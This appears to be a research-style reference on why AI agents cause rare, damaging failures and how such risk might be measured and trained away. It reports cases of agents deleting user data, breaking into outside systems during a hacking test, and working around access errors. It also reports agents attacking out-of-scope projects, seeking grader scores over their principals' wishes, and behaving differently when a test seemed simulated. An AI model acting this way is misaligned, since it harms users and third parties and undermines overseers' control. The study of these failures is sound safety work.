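Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton provide evidence from outside the companies. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each model attempted each task five times.

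A language model then looked for broken rules in the records. On τ-bench, these included making unauthorised changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to check a customer's identity and letting a customer talk the agent out of a policy. The safety score combines how often an agent broke a rule with how much harm it did:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

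A high-severity violation counts four times as much as a low-severity one, so an agent that did something very harmful in 1 task out of 100 would get the same score, 0.99, as an agent that did something slightly harmful in 4. If a deletion counts as high severity, the fast method on the shared server would score 0.9999.

The most recent leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common error was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would have cost a real airline or its customer money. Safety improved more than some other aspects of reliability. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some attempts, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

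This is modestly good news, but the study is too small to measure rare disasters. Each model attempted 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. By the rule of three, even 130 runs without a severe violation would rule out only rates above about 1 in 43, and they rule out less than that because the runs repeat the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a language model isn't a fully reliable judge of safety.

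### Mistakes, permissions or rewards?

OpenAI thinks its coding agents generally misbehave because they are too eager to finish the task and interpret instructions too permissively, treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that Sol misbehaved more than GPT-5.5 partly because Sol was more persistent when it reasoned at length. Prompts that told Sol to keep going could make the problem worse.

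The $HOME deletions look like plain mistakes, because erasing the user's home folder doesn't help finish a task, and Kudish's agent had already finished. Skill also seems to matter. In OpenAI's overwriting test, Luna damaged data most often and also completed the smallest share of the tasks on which it did no damage (44%).

But training can still lead to mistakes. Checking a location before deleting it takes time, and an agent scored only on finished tasks gains nothing from the check unless a mistaken deletion would make the task fail. The fast method's deletions on the shared server are mistakes of this kind.

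Some cases are hard to describe as slips. Sol chose the wrong virtual machines after failing to find the ones its instructions named. Mythos 5 showed signs of knowing that its actions were not allowed. If Vaughan's account is accurate, Sol also meant to run the tests that erased Lemos's database, though it may not have realised that the database was live.

Broad permissions help explain why these errors do so much damage. An agent that runs the wrong command in a sandbox can damage only what is in the sandbox. But permissions don't explain why the agent ran the command, or why Sol caused more trouble than Astra on the same tasks. Instructions also matter, since the policy on asking for approval eliminated the destructive actions in Sol's workplace test without any change to the model.

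The clearest evidence that rewards can lead agents to harm outsiders is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that training may have contributed by rewarding increasingly elaborate forms of cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

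Most of the agents already had the answer to their problem. But some had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, and the claim spread among the agents, so many kept working to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the extra work could not have raised their scores. The agents were acting on a belief about how they would be scored, so a slip or a broad permission wouldn't explain what they did.

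The test conditions were unusual, however, because the problems were extremely hard and OpenAI ran the test without many of its normal safeguards. OpenAI later found that its usual setup for customers could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. The incident is also only indirect evidence about lost data, because the main harm was a break-in, not a deletion.

OpenAI has since increased its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI also says that Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks.

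Astra then did better than Sol on several tests that OpenAI wrote after training it. In one, the agent runs into an access error or a policy warning partway through a task. When the models reasoned for as long as possible, Sol looked for a way around the obstacle in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. We would expect this if rewarding completion had been part of the problem. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes improvements to everything from the data used in early training to the grading, so we can't credit the grading alone for the difference.

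*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI trained away particular behaviours but left the underlying tendency in place. It says that minor flags were almost as common for Astra as for Sol, which contradicts the figures in the system card. Its stronger evidence is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra very difficult hacking problems in a simulation. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects that were outside the scope of the task. If the projects had been real, the attacks would have harmed the people who maintain and use them.

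When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. That supports OpenAI's view that its agents read instructions too permissively. It also suggests that Astra still does so, although the institute warns that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated and may have behaved differently as a result.

OpenAI's response to the file deletions also addresses more than one possible cause. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unsigned news digest, the company told Codex not to reuse settings such as $HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions and added safety training.

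### Does training for helpfulness make agents reckless?

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested whether training a careful agent to be more helpful makes it less careful, as it should if rewarding completion makes agents careless. The tests used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model imitates the agent's tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one task, a user whose disk is almost full asks the agent to delete as many files as possible, and the agent has to work out that it shouldn't delete the important ones.

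A second language model gives each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, so the helpfulness score works much like the recorded score in the shared-server example. In one task, a user asked for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how much. The agent guessed a dose and overwrote an existing prescription. Any harm would have fallen on the patient, who was simulated. The attempt scored 3 for helpfulness and only 1 for safety.

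All 19 of the openly available models in the study did poorly on safety from the start, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become less safe with helpfulness training, so Plaut first trained four of them to be safer, then trained them to be more helpful. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of recorded attempts at a task to train a model to favor the higher-scoring attempt.

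To measure how much of the safety survived, Plaut calculated

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

For example, if a model scored 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after both, its persistence would be 84%. The actual average across the four models was also 84%, with a range of 64% to 105%. When safety training came second, it erased nearly all of the gains in helpfulness.

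The second stage did make the models a little more helpful and a little less safe, as the reward explanation predicts. Across all the training runs, models that gained safety tended to lose helpfulness in proportion. Even training on both scores at once didn't produce an agent that did well on both, although some agents do, such as GPT-5.1, which scored about 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness. An agent can usually score full marks on both by finding out what is safe before it acts.

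So training for helpfulness didn't easily undo earlier safety training. This counts against a simple version of the reward explanation, in which any training towards completing tasks quickly makes an agent reckless. But the experiment covered only four fairly small models, one benchmark and one training method, and Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. DPO also trains a model on a fixed set of attempts. An agent that learns by trial and reward can discover shortcuts that nobody recorded, which is how the agent on the shared server would come to prefer the fast method.

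The experiment also can't show why the original models acted too soon. Their developers may have rewarded them for completing tasks or given them too little practice with tools.

### How to tell whether the score is to blame

A score could cause the damage in two ways. Training might reward quick, careless work until it becomes a habit, even if the agent never thinks about the score. Or the agent might work out what the score counts and deliberately pursue it. Researchers would need different experiments to detect each one.

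Researchers could test for a careless habit by training two copies of the same model on clean-up tasks with identical tools, permissions and instructions. One copy would earn points only for finishing, while the other would also lose points for destroying data. The main comparison should be between the first copy and the original model, because greater care in the second copy would show only that penalties work. If rewarding completion causes the problem, the first copy should destroy more data than it did before training, particularly on tasks where skipping a check helps it finish. If the damage comes from lack of skill, it should become less common as the agent improves.

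*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a way to detect deliberate score-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a certain behaviour while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then follows its own graders, the model prioritises the score over the other authority's wishes.

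They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities, before any safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded than an early version's did. The method also gave sensible results on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. On one coding preference, the gap between its two copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

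These experiments covered coding style and honesty, but the same method could help test why agents delete data. One copy of an agent would learn that graders care only about finished clean-ups while the company's leadership wants every file protected, and the second copy would learn the opposite. If the copies had the same skill and permissions but the first deleted far more files, that would be good evidence that it was deliberately seeking a higher score. If both deleted files equally often, the cause could still be a careless habit that training had rewarded, because a habit doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its graders.

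## How do rare failures pass from one component to the next?

Rare failures pass from one component to the next mostly because one component leaves checks to another. A program that hands its work on can finish more tasks by checking less, provided a later component catches its mistakes. Its score reflects the extra finished tasks, while a mistake that gets through counts against a later component or against none.

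Suppose the agent on the shared server sends its choices to a second program instead of deleting folders itself. The second program checks them against the ownership records and blocks 99% of wrong deletions. The fast method chooses another team's folder in 1 task in 10,000, so a team now loses data in only 1 task in a million. The average outside loss falls from 0.2 points per task to 0.002. That is well below the 0.05 points that the fast method gains over the careful one, so the fast method is now the better choice.

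Training could then favour an even faster method that chooses the wrong folder in 1 task in 100 and succeeds on 97% of the rest. A blocked deletion scores 0, like any other failure, so this method's recorded average is about 0.960, compared with 0.950 for the fast method. The checker still misses 1 wrong deletion in 100, so another team again loses data once in 10,000 tasks. The checker is as accurate as before, but its only remaining benefit is a slightly higher average score.

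### Two checks and twenty components

Even these figures come from multiplying the agent's failure rate by the checker's, which works only if the two fail independently. The same was true of the agent's errors about owners and recent edits. The table shows how often two checks both fail if each fails 1% of the time.

| Share of each check's failures with a common cause | Both checks fail |
|---|---|
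| None (independent) | 1 case in 10,000 |
| A tenth | about 1 in 925 |
| Half | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

When only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the two checks fail together nearly eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. On the server, for example, a missing ownership record could easily mislead both the agent and the checker.

Two AI models may also be less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on questions that both had got wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of these, which is unsurprising because one was based on the other. But agreement was also higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. These results don't measure how often one model would miss another's error when asked to look for it, but a checker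 that would have made the same mistake is probably less likely to notice it.

When every component in a chain has to work, each one adds its own chance of failure. If a job passes through twenty components that each fail independently once in 10,000 tasks, and any failure spoils the job, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about one job in 500. If a common cause made all twenty components always fail on the same jobs, only one job in 10,000 would go wrong.

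The people responsible for each component could easily miss this, because a component has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure. Over 1,000 runs, the whole chain has an 86% chance of failing at least once.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber Advanced Technologies Group test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

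| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| about 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system begins a gradual slowdown |
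| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The first failure passed from one part of the software to another. Uber had not designed the system to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Whenever her label changed, the software that predicted her path stopped using her earlier movements, so it often treated her as stationary. The software that planned the car's route then had no predicted collision to avoid.

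Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres needlessly. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* gives the same explanation. The concern was reasonable, because Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Needless hard braking could have caused more rear-end collisions.

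During the delay, either the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was to take over. But the car didn't alert her when the delay began. If she didn't take over and the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The car's factory equipment might have saved Herzberg. Volvo had fitted automatic emergency braking, but the test car switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread signals, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10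 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so these results may be too favourable.

That left the operator as the last barrier. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB judged her failure to watch the road to be the probable cause of the crash. It also called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and listed Uber's failure to deal with this among the contributing causes.

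Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the car driving itself. Someone who rarely has to intervene tends to pay less attention, so a more reliable system can make its human backup less reliable. This is a good reason not to multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.

Engineers, not a learning agent, chose to delay the brakes to reduce false alarms. They also disabled the factory braking and relied on the operator to cover both gaps, and they could explain their reasons for both decisions. The case resembles the shared server because Uber got a car that made fewer needless manoeuvres, while a third party bore much of the added risk.

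By the time the one-second delay began, only harder braking than Uber's limits allowed could have prevented the collision, so the delay alone doesn't explain the death. After the crash, Uber changed the system to use its maximum braking even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving, so the incompatibility was evidently solvable.

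### Code that works but isn't secure

Training may have led to a similar trade-off in coding agents. An agent that deletes a database causes obvious damage, but one that writes insecure code can leave a program that works normally until somebody attacks it. By then the agent has finished its task, and the program's owner and users bear the loss.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, used a benchmark called SusVibes to measure how often this happens. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program to an agent and accepting the result with little review.) They collected 186 open-source software features that a human programmer had once written insecurely and somebody had later fixed. They removed each feature, asked an agent to write it again, and tested separately whether the result worked and whether it was secure. The task descriptions didn't mention security, although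 the prompt included a general reminder about it.

The agent that completed the most tasks wrote working code for 57% of them, but wrote code that was also secure for only 11.8% of the tasks. About four in five of its working solutions therefore had a security flaw. In one task, the agent wrote a password check for Django, a popular tool for building websites. The check's response time depended on whether the username existed, so attackers could time the responses to find real usernames, then target those people with phishing messages.

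The newest comparable results show the same gap with much stronger agents. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six agents on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. The researchers then retested four of the agents with one added sentence asking for secure code.

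| Agent | Benchmark | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SusVibes | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SusVibes | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Last Secure Code Benchmark | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the added sentence | Last Secure Code Benchmark | 87.6% | 46.2% |

The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the table doesn't show how much agents have improved. Both consist of tasks built around known vulnerabilities, so the results don't show that most programs written by agents have such flaws. Flaws are common in these tests, but losses may be rare, because attackers will never exploit many flaws. Neither benchmark measures how often attacks would happen or how much damage they would do.

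Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap could exist because developers focus on training agents to pass tests. The effect of the added sentence fits this explanation. It nearly doubled Sol's share of secure solutions and lowered its share of working ones by only 1.5 points, so Sol could often write secure code but didn't do so by default. Two other agents improved by about 16 and 17 points, but the fourth gained only 1.1.

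Imitation probably explains some of the flaws too. People wrote the original insecure code, and security experts who examined failed attempts found that agents had reproduced vulnerable code from memory. An agent could learn to do that from its training text without being rewarded for skipping checks.

Insecure code can also make the next agent that works on the same project less likely to write secure code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of the same project. Similar code elsewhere in the project was less secure in one version. Across 20 pairs of tasks in C and C++, the share of secure solutions averaged 35.4 percentage points lower in that version. For Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

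When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. A review before release could therefore catch many of these flaws, though it would still miss about three in ten. Repair seems harder. *SecProbe* (2026) asked agents to find and repair vulnerabilities in 353 tasks, and no agent fully succeeded on more than 30% of them.

A different model may review code better than the model that wrote it. Wu and colleagues tested six agents and found that 44% of the tasks got a secure, working solution from at least one of them, compared with 25.1% from the best single agent. But the top two agents both failed on 64% of the tasks, more than the 56% or so expected if their failures were unrelated.

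### Errors in chains of AI agents

Researchers know much less about how often errors cascade through multi-agent systems in real use. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks published up to March 2026. Nine dealt mainly with risks from interacting agents, and all nine ran in isolated test environments with limited tools. None of the 40 tested cascading failures between agents in production. Existing measurements come from small experiments and from studies of past failures.

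In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into groups of agents answering questions and measured how each agent responded to a faulty input. They combined these measurements to predict how far an error would change the final answer. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Giving extra evidence to an agent chosen using the measurements raised accuracy by 19 points on average. The method can help decide where to put a check, but the results can't show how often errors arise, because the researchers inserted them.

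A later stage can also make an answer worse. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, arranged three models as a planner, an executor and a critic, each of which could change the previous answer. On one set of programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.2% by itself. When its answers then went through two weaker models, the final score was 71.7%. Passing on each answer in a consistent, validated format brought the score back to 99.2%. These models are old now, and the questions were multiple choice, but the result is a good reason to measure how many correct answers a checker makes wrong, as well as how many wrong answers it corrects.

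Checking only at the end can be too late. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracked false claims through a chain of agents writing financial analysis. Without a check, 60.7% of the false claims survived, and a check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%. Earlier agents had turned specific figures into confident prose, so the final checker lacked the information it needed. The chance of a false claim escaping rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last.

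An error is also harder to trace when its effect appears many steps later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs, in which the visible effect came a median of five recorded steps after the error. Often one agent formed a false belief and passed it to another, which acted on it. In one of the systems, 90% of the failed runs contained unused evidence against the error. Since the analysis covers only failures, we don't know how many similar errors the agents caught in time.

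A check can report success without running. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in which 67 checks passed for months because the program meant to run them looked for their code in the wrong place, found nothing to run and reported success. The developers discovered this only when they deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check still passed.

### When is it efficient to pass the risk on?

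There is a good argument for leaving some errors to a later stage, because if all twenty components in a chain checked everything, they would mostly repeat each other's work. Each check can go where it takes the least work, as long as whoever runs that stage knows what to expect. For example, a publisher doesn't ask authors to remove every typo before the proofreader sees the book.

Suppose the shared server keeps deleted folders for 30 days. Storage lowers the full result by the equivalent of 0.001 points per task, and restoring a folder lowers it by 1 point. If the other team always notices a missing folder in time, the fast method's average full result is about 0.949, compared with 0.90 for the careful method. The agent still passes on its mistakes, but the server can now undo them with little loss, so nobody should insist on the careful method.

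This depends on the team finding out within 30 days. If it opens the folder only at the end of the quarter, the backup is gone, each deletion again causes a 2,000-point loss, and the fast method's full average drops to 0.749. Telling the team that an agent might delete its folders, or keeping the backups for 100 days, could make the arrangement efficient again.

The later stage also has to cope with the errors it actually receives. A checker designed for 1 wrong deletion in 10,000 tasks may be inadequate if the agent's error rate rises to 1 in 100, as with the even faster method above. Someone has to keep measuring the errors that reach the checker, including those it blocks, because the rise can take a long time to show up in the number of deletions that get through.

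Dealing with insecure code often costs least before release. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes almost no effort, and a review by another model costs little compared with a serious breach. The program's users can rarely inspect its code and may not know that an agent wrote it. Leaving the flaws for them to discover saves the developer some work, but it passes the risk to people who can't deal with it for less.

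Dividing work sensibly is harder when the components belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. A company might have good reason to rely on its customer's checks but no way to see whether they work. Charging each component for its share of the system's risk could encourage more care, but the companies would first need to share enough records to work out where a failure began.

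## What changes when an agent is trained on its worst outcomes?

The agent takes more care to avoid losses that lower its own score, but not losses that fall only on others. This training usually maximises conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share of outcomes, instead of the overall average. It can work very well in experiments where a rare disaster lowers the agent's own return. On the shared server, it makes the fast method look even better.

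### VaR and CVaR

Both measures depend on α, the share of outcomes that counts as "the worst". Value-at-risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of that share. For a return R,

VaR_α(R) = the smallest z for which P(R ≤ z) ≥ α

CVaR is the average of the VaR at every level from 0 to α:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(R) dβ

When returns vary continuously, CVaR equals the average of all returns at or below the VaR (Luo and Delage, 2026, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*). Many finance papers measure losses instead of returns and use α for the fraction of outcomes outside the worst tail, so their CVaR at 95% is CVaR at 5% here.

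Suppose a method has ten equally likely returns:

−20, −4, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12

The average is 4. At α = 20%, the worst share is the first two returns, so the VaR is −4 and the CVaR is −12.

In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev found another way to write CVaR, which turns it into an optimisation problem:

CVaR_α(R) = the maximum over y of { y − (1/α) E[(y − R)⁺] }

Here (y − R)⁺ is the amount by which R falls short of y, or zero if it doesn't. For the ten returns above:

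| y | Average shortfall below y | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | −20 |
| −10 | 1.0 | −15 |
| −4 | 1.6 | −12 |
| 5 | 3.6 | −13 |
| 8 | 5.0 | −17 |

The formula's highest value is −12, the CVaR, which it reaches when y is the VaR of −4. (With only ten outcomes, any y between −4 and 3 gives the same value.) This form is useful because fixing y leaves only an ordinary average, which standard reinforcement learning can already maximise.

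### Why VaR is not enough

If the worst of the ten returns were −2,000 instead of −20, the VaR at 20% would still be −4, while the CVaR would fall to −1,002. An agent that maximised VaR would accept that larger loss to raise the second-worst return from −4 to −3. This is why Luo and Delage warn that maximising a single VaR may fail to penalise catastrophes.

Choosing between the methods by VaR would give a bad result on the shared server even if the score counted every deletion in full. The fast method falls short of a full success on about 5% of tasks, so its VaR at 10% is 1. The careful method fails on 10% of tasks, so its VaR is 0. The fast method would rank higher no matter how many points a deletion lost the other team.

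Banks and funds face the same problem when they use VaR to limit what traders may do. Basak and Shapiro (2001) showed that traders under a VaR limit can incur larger losses in the worst states of the market. For example, a trader who sells insurance against an event with a 1% chance can satisfy a limit on VaR at 5%, however much the insurance would have to pay out.

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) says researchers also prefer CVaR because it is coherent. Coherence is a set of conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet. One is that the measured risk of two losses together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Suppose each of two servers has an independent 4% chance of an outage that loses 100 points. The VaR at 5% is zero for each server alone but 100 for the pair, because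 the chance of at least one outage is 7.8%. The CVaR at 5% is 80 for each server alone and about 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160.

### Exponential utility

The main alternative to CVaR has no cutoff. Exponential utility takes every outcome into account, with a weight that grows exponentially as outcomes get worse. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, define it as

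J_β = (1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

where a negative β makes the agent risk-averse. When β is close to zero, this is approximately the average return plus β/2 times the variance.

The two policies from the start of this reference show how it behaves. Policy A returns 9 or 11 equally often. Policy B returns 11 in 99 episodes out of 100 and −89 in the other.

| | Average | Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | CVaR at 1% |
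|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Policy B | 10 | 9.3 | −43.0 | −89 |

An agent can work out a version of exponential utility one step at a time, which is much harder with CVaR. Whether a gamble could put an episode in the worst 5% depends on how the episode has gone so far. An agent 50 points ahead can lose 10 and still finish well above the cutoff, but an agent only 5 points ahead might not. The best policy for CVaR may therefore depend on the rewards already collected. Some researchers add a running total of rewards to what the agent observes, and others settle for a policy that ignores the total.

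Applying exponential utility step by step isn't quite the same as applying it once to the whole return, although Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that the gap shrinks as β approaches zero. Choosing β can also be hard when losses are very large. On the server, with deletions counted in full and β at −0.1, a loss of 2,000 points enters the formula as e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits. The fast method would be worth about −1,908, almost as if every clean-up deleted somebody's data. With β at −0.001, it would be worth 0.31, compared with 0.90 for the careful method.

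### How CVaR training works

The usual way to train an agent on CVaR is a policy gradient, a method that repeatedly makes small changes to the agent's parameters θ in the direction that seems to improve the objective. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe the standard version in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
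2. Rank them by return, and find q̂, the return at the edge of the worst α share.
3. Discard every episode with a return above q̂.
4. Make the actions in the remaining episodes less probable, in proportion to how far each return was below q̂.

As a formula, the change is in the direction of

(1/(αN)) × Σ (Rᵢ − q̂) × Σ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

where the first sum covers the episodes that remain and the second covers the steps in each episode. The last term is the direction that would make action a more probable in situation s. Since Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive, the update pushes the agent away from what it did.

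If the ten returns above came from ten episodes and α were 20%, q̂ would be −4. The method would give the episode that returned −20 a weight of −16, give the one that returned −4 a weight of zero, and discard the other eight. The agent would therefore learn only what to avoid, and only from the episode that returned −20.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues tested this method in a small maze with two routes to a target. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The shorter route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and, when present, takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The agent can't tell in advance whether the guard is there or how many points it will take.

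The toll averages 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per crossing, which is less than the penalty for the long path's extra steps, so the short path has the higher average return. But tolls vary widely. In the worst 5% of crossings, which are the quarter of guard encounters with the highest tolls, the toll averages about 76 points. The long path is therefore better on CVaR at 5%.

| Training objective | Average return | CVaR at 5% | What the agent learned |
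|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 4 | −63 | The short path |
| CVaR, basic method | −32 | −32 | To avoid the guard, but not to reach the target |
| CVaR, improved method | 2 | −7 | The long path |

The improved method lowered average return by 2 points and raised CVaR by 56, which is a good trade for anyone who can't withstand an occasional huge toll. The basic method also beat the agent trained on averages by the measure it was meant to improve, but the agent it produced was useless.

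### Why the basic method stalls

Each round of training used 400 episodes, and the basic method learned from the worst 20. At first, about 70% of all episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long one. As the agent learned to avoid the guard, the long path's share rose to as much as half. The long path was the right answer, but its successes were never among the worst 20 episodes, so the method discarded them all.

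After about ten rounds, the worst 20 episodes in most batches all returned −32, because the agent had wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target. In those batches, every Rᵢ − q̂ was zero, so the update was zero too.

Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They prove that it is nearly impossible to escape once the worst returns are identical over a share b of episodes that is larger than α. The chance of escaping within n rounds is at most

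n × e^(−2N(b − α)²)

The chance is below one in 10 million, even over a million rounds, when α is 5%, b is 25% and each round has 400 episodes. Larger batches reduce it further. Starting from an agent already trained on averages doesn't help either, because that agent takes the short path.

The improved method makes two changes. It starts with α at 100%, which is ordinary training on the average, and gradually lowers it to 5% over the first 80% of training, so that the agent learns from its successes early on. It also learns which conditions are dangerous and creates them more often, here by making the guard more common and the tolls higher, then corrects for this with importance sampling. Neither change alone was enough in the maze. The agent learned the short path with only the gradual start, and training stalled as before with only the extra guards.

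The same improved method did well in a driving simulation. The agent had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds while seeing everything 0.7 seconds late. The driver chose a new action every 1.5 seconds, with a 0.2% chance each time of braking hard, so hard braking occurred in about 4% of episodes. With α at 1%, the improved method reduced the average loss in the worst episodes by 28% compared with the alternatives. Its agent kept a safer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare crashes seen with the agent trained on average performance. The basic CVaR method did worse than ordinary training, even when both were measured by CVaR.

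In a third task, an agent rented servers to handle requests from users, with a sudden peak in demand about once in 72 episodes. Compared with ordinary training, the improved method cut costs in the worst 1% of episodes by 44% and raised average costs by only 7%. The agent trained this way normally kept five servers running and added more when a peak came, while the agent trained with the basic CVaR method kept eight running all the time.

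These are good results, but the second change requires control over the training environment. A researcher can send more guards into a simulated maze, but most real tasks don't allow that kind of control. Someone also has to guess which conditions matter before the method can learn to create them.

### Learning from every episode

Later methods are designed to avoid the stall without that control. Luo and colleagues combine an ordinary policy with an adjustable one, because many tasks require caution only in certain places. In their version of the maze, the agent needed to behave differently mainly near the start, where it chose between the two routes.

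*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but lowers any return above a limit C to C, then maximises the average of all the capped returns. With the ten returns above and a cap of −4, one return stays at −20 and the other nine become −4. The agent gains nothing from raising a return of 10 to 12, but it still gains from raising a return of −20 to 10, and that successful episode stays in the training data.

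If C is the VaR of the best CVaR policy, the two problems have the same solution. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which contains the same capped average when y is fixed at C. Nobody knows that VaR before training, so the method estimates it from recent episodes and sets a minimum for the cap.

The researchers made the maze harder by removing the 32-point limit on the cost of steps, then trained six agents with each method:

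| Method | Learned the long path | Learned the short path | Never reliably reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic CVaR method | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The results depended heavily on the minimum cap. When it was too high, agents in the maze settled on the short path. In a simulated moon landing, the method worked consistently only when the minimum cap was taken from an agent already trained on average performance.

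Unlike reward clipping, which can hide a disaster, return capping limits only the gains and leaves every recorded loss at its full size.

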